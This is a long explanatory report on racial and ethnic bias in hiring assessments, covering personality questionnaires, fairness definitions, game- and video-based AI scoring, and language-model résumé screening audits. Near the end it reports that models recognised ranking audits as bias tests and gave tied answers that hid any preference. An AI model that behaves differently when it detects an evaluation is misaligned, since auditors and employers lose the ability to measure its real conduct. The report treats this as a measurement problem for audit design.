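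The most relevant study of real applicants, *Race, job applicants, and the five-factor model of personality* (Collins and Gleaves, 1998), analysed adjective ratings from 184 African American and 168 white applicants. Forcing the loadings, the correlations between traits and the trait averages to be equal across the two groups did not significantly worsen the model's fit. That is reassuring, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 352. The five traits were also highly correlated in both groups, probably because applicants were describing an ideal employee. If so, the invariance partly reflects both groups having the same ideal in mind.

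Item-level studies are less reassuring. *Gender and ethnicity differences on the Abridged Big Five Circumplex* (2009) found differential item functioning (DIF) by sex or between Black and white Americans in 33 of 45 narrow-trait scales, with more DIF by ethnicity than by sex. *Gender and Ethnicity-Based Differential Item Functioning on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* found several biased items on every scale among managers. By contrast, Hogan Assessment Systems' *Australian Race/Ethnicity Equivalence of the HPI, HDS, and MVPI* (2023) reports little DIF by ethnicity in the company's own tests, but Hogan has a commercial interest in that result.

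These results conflict less than they seem to. Many items can show DIF while the total score shows almost none, because an item that lowers a group's score by half a point may be offset by another that raises it by the same amount. The number of flagged items is therefore a poor guide to how much of a score gap is spurious, and researchers have to add up the effects across the scale to find out.

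Nobody has a reliable general figure for the share of the American ethnic gaps that DIF explains, but the gaps are small enough that the share could be large. On the ten-item scale in the earlier example, two faulty items would account for all of a gap of 0.20 and about half of a gap of 0.38, the size that Foldes and colleagues found between white and Asian people in even-temperedness. DIF could also be hiding a larger gap. An employer can find out how DIF affects its own test only by analysing its applicants' answers.

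### Differential prediction

Employers care less about a trait than about how well people do the job, so the other check compares scores with later performance. Differential prediction occurs when the same score predicts different performance in different groups. The standard test is a regression:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group) + error

Group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups. Suppose performance is rated out of 100, the score is measured in standard deviations from the average, b₀ is 60 and b₁ is 3.

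If b₂ is 2 and b₃ is zero, the lines are parallel and only the intercepts differ. An average score then predicts a rating of 60 for someone in the reference group and 62 for someone in the other group. A reference-group applicant needs a score of 0.67 for a predicted rating of 62. Using the reference group's line for everyone would underpredict the other group's performance, and a single pass mark would reject some of that group's members in favour of people likely to do worse.

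If b₃ is −2, the slopes differ as well. Each standard deviation on the test adds 3 points to the expected rating in the reference group but only 1 in the other group. The lines cross at a score of 1, so the test underpredicts the other group's performance for scores below 1 and overpredicts it for scores above 1. The test is also much less useful for choosing between members of the other group.

Aguinis and Culpepper found both intercept and slope differences in research on college admissions tests. There is little evidence on personality tests and ethnicity. In *Five-Factor Model Personality Measures and Sex-Based Differential Prediction of Performance*, Berry, Kim and colleagues (2012) reported that virtually no research in civilian jobs had examined even whether personality tests predict performance differently for men and women. *Differential Validity of the Five Factor Model* (2014)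 compared the validity of Big Five tests by sex, age and race among 5,052 working adults, and was the largest study of its kind at the time.

Even 5,052 people is not a large sample for testing whether a test predicts equally well across groups. Suppose a test's validity is 0.20 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers, who make up 15% of the sample. A study of 5,052 people would detect the difference about 74% of the time. An employer with 300 workers would detect it about 9% of the time, so a non-significant result from one employer of that size is almost no evidence of equal prediction.

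Autor and Scarborough's study of a retailer provides indirect evidence. Testing lengthened tenure by a similar amount among minority and white hires, which would be surprising if the scores were meaningless for one group. But tenure isn't the same as performance, and managers combined the scores with their own judgement.

If groups really differ in a trait, a test that measures it without bias but with imperfect reliability will show differential prediction, in the form of intercept differences. This is because part of any high score is luck, and probably a larger part for someone from a group with a lower average. If a test's reliability is 0.70 and a real difference in the trait lowers one group's average performance by 1 point, that group will perform 0.3 points worse than the other *at the same score*.

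### When the ratings are biased

The regression also assumes that the performance measure is fair. That measure is usually a supervisor's rating, and supervisors can be prejudiced or mistake an unfamiliar manner for poor work.

Suppose two groups are equally able, but the test gives one of them scores that are half a standard deviation too low, and supervisors rate its members 1.5 points too low. If each standard deviation on the test corresponds to 3 points in the ratings, the two errors match and a single regression line fits both groups. The analysis would find no bias, although both the test and the ratings are biased. If only the ratings were biased, the test would appear to overpredict the group's performance, and a critic could conclude that the group's test scores were too high.

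Sales figures, error counts and safety records are less open to prejudice than performance ratings, but a manager who gives some staff the worst shifts can distort those too. Developers who train video-interview models on human ratings face the same problem, because those ratings may reflect prejudice. Employers also have performance data only for the people they hired, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores do, and this makes any relationship between scores and performance harder to detect.

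### Why the definitions of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, a test generally can't give two groups equal selection rates, equal error rates and scores with the same predictive meaning at the same time. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in group A would earn a good rating on the job, compared with 40 of every 100 in group B. The table shows what happens under tests that each meet one of these conditions.

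| What the test equalises | Group | Pass, per 100 | Share of good workers who pass | Share of poor workers who pass | Share of those passing who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | A | 50 | 73% | 15% | 88% |
| | B | 50 | 88% | 25% | 70% |
| Error rates | A | 56 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| | B | 44 | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Predictive meaning | A | 60 | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| | B | 20 | 40% | 7% | 80% |

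In the last pair, a fail also means the same thing in both groups, because 30% of the people who fail in each group would have been good workers. But the impact ratio is then only 0.33. Equal error rates give a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Let p be the share of a group who would be good workers, T the share of good workers who pass and F the share of poor workers who pass. The selection rate is Tp + F(1 − p), and the share of those passing who are good is Tp divided by that rate. If T and F are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only if T equals F, in which case the test is useless because good and poor workers are equally likely to pass. A perfect test, with T at 100% and F at zero, has equal error rates and predicts equally well in both groups, but it still selects a larger share of the group with the higher p.

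Psychologists debated this conflict between definitions of test fairness in the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the debate to Anne Cleary, who defined a test as biased if a single regression line for all groups consistently predicts one group's performance too high or too low. Robert Thorndike proposed instead that each group's share of the people who pass should match its share of the people who would succeed. In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed the competing definitions as correlations and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well.

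His formulas show that the definitions of fairness disagree widely for tests that predict performance as weakly as most personality questionnaires do. Suppose performance correlates 0.1 with group membership and 0.2 with test scores. Cleary's definition then requires group membership to correlate 0.5 with scores (0.1 ÷ 0.2), and Thorndike's requires 0.1. A third definition, under which people who perform equally well get equal scores on average, requires 0.02 (0.1 × 0.2). For two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to score gaps of 1.15, 0.20 and 0.04 standard deviations. A test with a gap of 0.20 would be fair by Thorndike's definition, biased in favour of the lower-performing group by Cleary's, and biased against that group by the third.

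Computer scientists rediscovered much of this during an argument over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when groups differ in their rates of the outcome, a risk score generally can't both imply the same probability of that outcome in every group and keep its errors balanced across groups. Chouldechova published a similar result in 2017. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that "equality of opportunity", which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2016, is the same criterion that Nancy Cole proposed for tests in 1973. It requires that people who would succeed be equally likely to pass, whatever their group.

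Research on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976, partly because psychologists concluded that choosing between them was a matter of values. An employer that wants equal error rates puts capable applicants' chances first, while one that wants equal predictive meaning puts the accuracy of its own forecasts first. Both definitions rely on measured performance. If supervisors underrate group B, some of the 60 applicants per 100 whom the table counts as poor workers would be good ones, and a test that satisfied either definition according to those ratings would carry the supervisors' error into hiring.

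## Disparities in game-based and video assessments scored by AI

Games and automated video interviews do not use a questionnaire's answer scale. Instead, developers train a machine-learning model on people an employer has already hired or human raters have judged, and the model then scores new applicants. Dropping the answer scale avoids some problems, such as groups using "strongly agree" differently, but an ethnic gap in scores can still arise at any of seven steps.

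| Step | What happens | How a gap can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The applicant plays a game or answers a question on camera | People unused to such games, or worried about their accent, do worse than they would at work |
| Recorded behaviour | Software logs taps and timings, or sound and pictures | An old phone adds delay, or a poor connection drops words |
| Features | Software turns the recording into numbers, such as reaction times or word counts | Speech recognition garbles some accents, or a number acts as a proxy for ethnicity |
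| Training labels | Developers supply examples of success | Most current staff come from one group, or raters favour one |
| Model | An algorithm finds the features that best predict the labels | The model reproduces a gap in the labels, or enlarges it |
| Score | The model rates each applicant | Scores are less accurate for groups with few training examples |
| Cut-off | The employer or vendor sets a pass mark | A stricter cut-off lowers the impact ratio |

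The task itself can put some people at a disadvantage. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of applicants' experiences with AI interviewers, one applicant whose first language was not English said that masking an accent was stressful in itself. Masking an accent also leaves less attention for answering the question.

The choice of training examples can lead a model to use a proxy, a measurement that carries information about ethnicity without recording it. For each client, the vendor pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model learned what set staff apart from other players, which may differ from what sets good workers apart from bad ones. Suppose 95% of the chosen employees are white and 5% are Black, compared with 70% and 30% of the random profiles. If the games revealed ethnicity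 perfectly, an accurate model would give a white player about eight times the odds of being an employee that it gave a Black player, even if both would do the job equally well. Real games reveal ethnicity far less clearly, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities during training, but training on mostly white staff still pushes a model toward favoring white players.

A model can widen a group difference that was small in the human ratings used to train it. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, trained a model on human ratings of 511 students in mock video interviews. Men and women had equal selection rates when the top 10% were chosen by the raters' hireability scores, but men had an impact ratio of 0.70 when the model's scores were used. Women's lead in average scores also grew from 0.11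 to 0.37 standard deviations. This may be partly because a model's predictions usually vary less than the ratings it was trained on. If the standard deviation shrinks to 60% of its original value and the difference between group averages stays the same, a d of 0.10 becomes 0.17. The study compared only men and women, but the same arithmetic applies to ethnic groups.

### Four million applications to play games

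The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues. The paper uses pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

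Each applicant played 12 or 16 games, and the model for the position scored the applicant between 0 and 1. The study counts scores above 0.5 as recommendations, though some clients used finer grades. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. The researchers treated the rest as rejected because a position drew 2,404 applications on average and a hiring manager was unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants.

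Across all positions combined, the impact ratios relative to white applicants were 0.90 for Black, 0.91 for Asian and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Under US guidelines, however, each job is assessed separately, so Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with the most successful group at each position. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

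| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The 11,513 extra recommendations equal 29% of the Black applications to the affected positions, so Black applicants' pass rate there was on average 29 percentage points below the top group's. For Asian applicants, the gap was 25 points. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

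A tenth of positions accounted for a quarter of Black applications because some of those positions were very popular. Sample size may also play a part, since a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when many people applied. Adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical jobs (16.7% of positions) than in sales (3.1%), but those percentages represent only eight positions in computing and mathematics and two in sales.

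Comparing each group with the best-performing group tends to exaggerate gaps, but that can't explain much of the result, because White applicants were compared the same way and met the threshold at only four positions.

The missing data are a bigger problem. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, so race data may be missing for all of an employer's applicants. The number of affected positions is probably an undercount. It is harder to tell whether their share is too high or too low, because employers that collected the data may have been more careful than the rest, or may have had more American jobs.

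The applicants were also spread around the world, but the form used American racial categories. Only 16% reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. For a position open worldwide, a gap between Asian and white applicants could partly be a gap between people in India and people in Britain.

The study's researchers had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't test whether the scores were valid predictors of it or whether another model would have served an employer equally well with a smaller gap. They also didn't know whom the employers finally hired.

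Besides its pooled analysis, pymetrics can cite an audit it funded. Outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company did constrain them during training to avoid adverse impact. This finding is compatible with the later results, because a model can have no gap between groups among the people used to build it and a large one among the people who apply for a particular job.

### Rejection by one employer after another

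An applicant rejected by one employer has less reason to expect a different result from the next if both use the same vendor. Twelve of pymetrics' games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at every client during that time. In a few cases, employers also shared a model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found 42 models in use at more than one company, although few people applied to two employers with the same one.

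Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. To judge whether that is a lot, the researchers calculated what would happen if each decision were independent. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, then

P(rejected by all k positions) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The researchers calculated a baseline, the share of people who would be rejected from every position they applied to if the decisions were independent. They did this for the positions each person chose and averaged the results. If every position rejected 42% of applicants, for example, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications.

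In the study's headline result, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all of them. That is about 21 people, since only 522 applied to exactly ten. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on about 35,700 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

For comparison, the researchers analysed a correspondence study by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The independence baseline worked well there. It predicted that 33% of fictitious applicants with four applications would hear from nobody, and 29% did. For ten applications, the predicted figure was 6.4% and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across the whole range of application counts, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

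Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections may therefore be a feature of relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even if ten employers used ten unrelated, sensible tests, they would reject some of the same people, and repeated rejections would exceed the independence baseline. Separating the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences in ability would require testing the same real people with several vendors' assessments, or measuring how well they could do the job.

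In a simulation, the researchers had 495 models score a random sample of 939 applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The study doesn't report repeated rejection by race, but a racial gap would compound even if decisions were independent. At the pooled pass rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, 3.0% of white and 5.1% of Black applicants who each submitted four independent applications would be rejected all four times. A Black applicant would therefore be 1.7 times as likely as a white applicant to be rejected every time.

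### Models that learn first impressions

Developers of video assessments often have no record of how the people on camera performed at work, so they train the model on observers' opinions. Computer scientists call the result *apparent* personality, because it describes the impression someone makes. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known dataset of this kind, which is now old. It contains 10,000 clips, each 15 seconds long, from about 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Online workers judged each speaker's Big Five traits and whether to invite the speaker to a job interview.

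The workers rated Black speakers slightly less favourably on all five traits and on the invitation score. The correlation between being Black and the invitation score was only −0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in that score. But when Escalante and colleagues counted an above-average score as an invitation, 56% of Asian, 54% of white and 44% of Black speakers got one. These rates give Black speakers an impact ratio of 0.82 relative to white speakers and 0.79 relative to Asian speakers.

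A model that predicts these labels well will learn whatever produced them. The best system correctly predicted in 77% of cases whether a speaker's invitation score was above average. A version that used only the face and background in the first frame was correct in 71%, so most of what the system could predict was visible before the speaker had said much. Both figures are probably too high, because 84% of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied a training clip. Escalante and colleagues didn't report the model's predictions by ethnicity, but among men of working age the predictions closely followed the labels in scoring older men higher. They presented such models as a way to study biased human judgement and warned against using them to reject people.

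Better raters reduce this problem but may not remove it. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019), five people rated the answers of about 250 volunteers in mock interviews. Two others then labelled each volunteer's race, accent, age, sex, weight and attractiveness, as well as the room behind them. A model given only those labels predicted above-average ratings about as well as a model that used the volunteers' words, voices and faces. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it sounds, because each volunteer answered eight questions and the same person could appear in both the training and test data, so the labels may have partly served to identify individuals. Some labels may also have correlated with real differences in skill.

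### HireVue's defence

HireVue is the largest target of these criticisms. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms in 2023. Four HireVue employees and an academic answer many of the criticisms in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues).

Their models score only the words in a software-generated transcript of each answer, using both which words appear and a numerical summary of their meaning in context. The developers left out tone of voice and facial expression, partly because earlier research had found larger group differences when models included nonverbal behaviour. The training procedure also penalised differences between groups. Thirty trained raters supplied the labels by scoring answers on 15 competencies, such as composure and teamwork, with at least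 two raters per answer. The raters were reported as 47% white, 40% Asian and 13% Hispanic, so none appears to have been Black.

The table gives the results for five of the competencies. A negative number means that the group averaged below white applicants.

| Competency | Asian, human raters | Asian, model | Black, human raters | Black, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
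| Service orientation | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Composure | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Team orientation | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to learn | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Liff and colleagues conclude that the differences are minimal and no larger than those in human ratings. This fairly describes their size, and the model clearly narrowed the largest Asian gaps. But comparing absolute sizes hides a change of direction for Black applicants. Human raters scored them above white applicants on 8 of the 15 competencies, while the models did so on only one. The model scores come from a much larger set of applicants than the human ratings, which may explain some of the change.

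Even the largest gap for Black applicants, 0.13 in composure, would give an impact ratio of 0.90 if half of the white applicants passed. If only a tenth passed, the ratio would be 0.79.

The true gaps are probably somewhat larger than the measured ones. HireVue had no self-reported ethnicity for these applicants, so it used software to guess ethnicity from a still image, with a reported accuracy of 87%. If the software randomly mislabelled 13% of the people in each of two equally large groups, the measured gap would be about a quarter smaller than the true one.

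### Accents and speech recognition

A model that scores only words still depends on a transcript. *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2024) compared human transcripts with those of four automatic systems for two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. In nearly all comparisons between groups, including native and non-native English speakers, and white people and people of colour, the commercial systems were significantly less accurate for one group than the other. But the errors produced no meaningful bias in the interview scores. A plausible reason is that the model combines evidence from hundreds of words, so a few wrong ones have little effect on the score.

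That is the most reassuring result on accents, but Hickman and colleagues defined bias as a departure from the human observers' scores. If the observers marked people down for their accents, a model that reproduced those scores would count as unbiased.

Newer systems can process speech directly, so accent could influence the score even when every word is understood. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested language models that answer spoken questions and found that speakers with Eastern European accents got the least helpful answers. The answers they received won 32% of head-to-head comparisons and lost to those for every other accent. The differences varied a lot in size between models. Giving advice differs from scoring an interview, but a vendor that switches from transcripts to audio can't rely on the results for transcripts.

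Scores based on text can also penalise how applicants speak. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how language models rate written interview answers. About half showed no significant bias against answers with markers of an accent, while Llama-3.3-70B, a large model, showed the strongest bias. All the models penalised hedging, such as "I think". This could hurt applicants from cultures where confident claims about oneself seem rude, although the experiment didn't compare cultures.

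Recent human labels seem fairer than the YouTube ones. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which presents a new set of video interviews, found that ethnicity had limited effects on observers' ratings of job-related competencies. But the analysis merged the smaller ethnic groups into one, so opposite differences between them could have cancelled out. Fair labels are also only one of the seven steps, and nobody has yet published a test of how a current commercial AI interviewer scores real applicants with different accents.

 

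### Do the scores predict performance?

Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 between HireVue's scores and job performance, across five employers and 1,124 workers. Uncorrected correlations for conscientiousness questionnaires are typically between 0.1 and 0.2, so the video interviews may predict performance somewhat better. They predicted it less well than structured interviews scored by people, for which a meta-analysis of 105 estimates gives a correlation of 0.32. All five HireVue results come from the vendor, whereas independent researchers have studied questionnaires for decades. Four of the five groups worked in call centres, where speaking well is much of the job, so the result may not apply to warehouse work.

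Supporters of video scoring also argue that it is harder to fake. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* presents automated interviews as an alternative to questionnaires on which applicants can exaggerate. But according to Liff and colleagues, in the research it describes, models trained to predict interviewers' impressions of personality were twice as accurate as those trained to predict people's descriptions of themselves. Switching from questionnaires to video may therefore reduce exaggeration by applicants but introduce the prejudices of the interviewers whose impressions the models are trained to predict.

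HireVue also argues more broadly that employers would realistically use human interviewers instead, who may be worse. Liff and colleagues call it "premature and shortsighted" to ban such tools categorically. The argument has force where an employer would otherwise use untrained interviewers, but the study compared the models with trained raters and didn't measure how HireVue's clients had assessed applicants before. It also gives one correlation between scores and performance for each employer's whole workforce, so it doesn't show whether scores predict performance equally well for Black, Hispanic and white staff. With 165 to 292 workers at each employer, even a large difference would have been easy to miss.

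## Racial bias in language models that screen applicants

Recruiters can screen applicants with a general-purpose language model without first training it on past employees or human ratings. Their written instruction, or prompt, can ask for a yes or no, a score from 1 to 10, or a ranking of several applicants. The model can also summarize a résumé for a manager who may never open the original.

Having a manager make the final decision offers only limited protection against a biased model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated model whose recommendations favored some races. Participants followed those recommendations up to 90% of the time.

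### How a paired audit works

A paired audit submits two applications that differ only in a cue to ethnicity, usually the name, and compares the outcomes. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than the same résumés with Black-sounding names.

If Yᵢ(white) and Yᵢ(Black) are the outcomes for the two versions of application i, and there are n pairs, the audit estimates

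gap = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(white) − Yᵢ(Black)]

The outcome can be a score, a salary, or a decision coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For decisions, a pair adds nothing to the sum if both versions get the same answer. If only the white version passes in b pairs and only the Black version passes in c pairs, the gap is (b − c) ÷ n. McNemar's test uses z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) to check whether chance could explain the difference between b and c.

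Qualifications are the same within each pair, so they can't explain the gap. But a name can also suggest class, age or citizenship, and the model may not associate it with the group the auditor had in mind.

### A reversal after 2023

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on fourteen models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to give an applicant a phone screen for a real entry-level vacancy. It included the employer, job title, location and date, but no job description. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white names, and the impact ratios are calculated from the published rates.

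| Model | Released | Pass rate | White rate minus Black rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 points | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 points | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 points | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points (not significant) | 1.00 |
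| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 points | 0.98 |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white version passed in 953 pairs and only the Black version in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives the gap of 2.12 points, and z is 13.6. Of the thirteen later models, none significantly favoured white names, nine significantly favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models.

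All of these ratios are far above 0.80. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within large American employers, but gaps in percentage points are hard to compare when pass rates differ so much. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of only about 3.2 points, but because employers called back so few people, that gap gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

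GPT-3.5-turbo was a very lenient screen, passing 91% of applicants, and it rejected those with Black names about 1.3 times as often as those with white names. If its answers came from a normally distributed score, the gap between the two groups would be about 0.13 standard deviations. With that gap, a stricter cutoff that passed only the top tenth of white applicants would lower the ratio of Black to white pass rates to about 0.79.

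The claim that newer models reversed the bias rests on good evidence about the newer models but thin evidence about older ones, since only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier audits, which had already found results in both directions. One of these audits, of about 361,000 résumés, found that a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

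### Why audits disagree

Racial bias in a language model depends partly on how developers train it. They first train a base model to predict ordinary text, then post-train it to follow instructions and human preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 20 post-trained and 9 base models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their race, sex and disability status. The candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to isolate the effect of race.

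The post-trained models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, which means they would choose the Black candidate in such a pair about 52% of the time. Wang and colleagues equate this advantage to about eight months of education. In a meta-analysis they cite, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones.

The headline finding is that post-training increased the Black advantage by 413%. The advantage started near zero, so a Black candidate's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified white candidate rose only from about 50.5% to 52.4%. Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%, because the base models had chosen almost at random. Much of the growth in the race effect may therefore have occurred because the models' answers became less random overall. The advantage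 also varied among Black candidates, because post-training added a penalty for those with no work experience, beyond the one that white candidates with no experience faced.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a weaker effect when they used names instead of stated race. The ten post-trained models they tested chose Black applicants between 0 and 5 percentage points more often. Post-training moved the average by 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants, but nearly all of that shift came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had favoured white names by about 7 points. The two studies used mostly different models, so the use of names may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

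The strength of the ethnic cue varies with the group and with how much of the résumé a model sees. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, using names and an added line about affiliations and languages. Four models identified Black applicants correctly in 98.5% of answers from the full résumé but only 46% from the name alone. They identified white applicants from the full résumé in only 8% of answers, and most of the other answers were that the group couldn't be determined. The white versions therefore worked more like résumés with no ethnic cue. The models may also have treated the added line as a qualification, for example when it mentioned a second language.

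Keita and colleagues asked five models to act as an ordinary recruiter and estimate a salary from each résumé, rather than make a callback decision. Out of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups, GPT-3.5 produced 19 significant differences, GPT-4o-mini 17, DeepSeek 16, Mistral 5 and Llama none. DeepSeek's estimates for Black men averaged $1,271 more than for white men, or about 1.5%. Asian versions of the résumés ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions lowest.

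In one of their results, Llama's estimates for Black men were $17,943 higher than for white men when the prompt described a senior HR expert. But the answers for the white and Native American versions came from a separate run, and those two groups differed by only $11. The change of run is a far more likely explanation for the larger gap than race, and an audit could easily mistake one for the other.

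The models also wrote short recommendations, the closest output in these studies to the summaries a manager might read. Under the senior prompt, the use of warm or assertive adjectives differed significantly by race in 48 of 130 comparisons. Of these differences, 27 matched common stereotypes and 21 contradicted them.

The wording of the job advertisement also matters. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair for the same job title. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, while the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how well the job suited a candidate whose race was stated in the prompt. In a separate task, the models played a job seeker of that race and rated the job seeker's interest.

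| Group | Suitability, inclusive advert | Suitability, "cultural fit" advert | Interest, inclusive advert | Interest, "cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 8.43 | 7.35 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 8.52 | 7.27 |

The change of wording cut Black candidates' lead over white candidates in suitability from 1.29 points to 0.09. In the job-seeker role, it turned a lead of 0.37 into a deficit of 0.54. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the suitability result as a penalty on non-white candidates. Non-white candidates' scores did fall further, but white candidates had the lowest score under both advertisements. The task was to match jobs to a candidate, as a job board does, so a screening tool might behave differently.

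Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An audit that leaves out such context can therefore miss a gap that appears when an employer adds its own.

### Rating one applicant or ranking several

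An employer can ask a model to score applicants one at a time or to rank them side by side. FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test by Martin Lukk in which models allocated charitable aid, suggested that this choice could reverse the bias. The same models favoured minority applicants when scoring them one at a time and penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the same thing did not happen in hiring, lending or medical triage. For hiring, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates.

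| Question | Difference between Black and white names in hiring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.047 points in favour of Black names | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes or no | 0.2 percentage points, with 56% shortlisted | Includes zero |
| Ranking of four | 0.008 positions | Includes zero |

None of the 36 planned comparisons across the three fields was significant after correction. The rating result is in the same direction as Lukk's but about half the size. The ranking data for hiring rule out a penalty on Black names as large as the largest Lukk reported for any group, but the data for lending and triage don't. Vohra and Ravikiran also let the models give tied ranks, whereas earlier audits forced a strict order, so the reversal could still occur when ties aren't allowed.

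The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data can't establish that the order effect is larger. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically would give some surnames a small, permanent advantage, which shuffling the list would spread evenly among applicants.

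Models can also easily recognise an audit when they are asked to rank applications. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models always tied them, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that a model was hiding a racial preference, but they do mean that such a test can't detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed strong and weak applications and balanced the names across them, after which only 2% of the models' descriptions mentioned fairness or bias.

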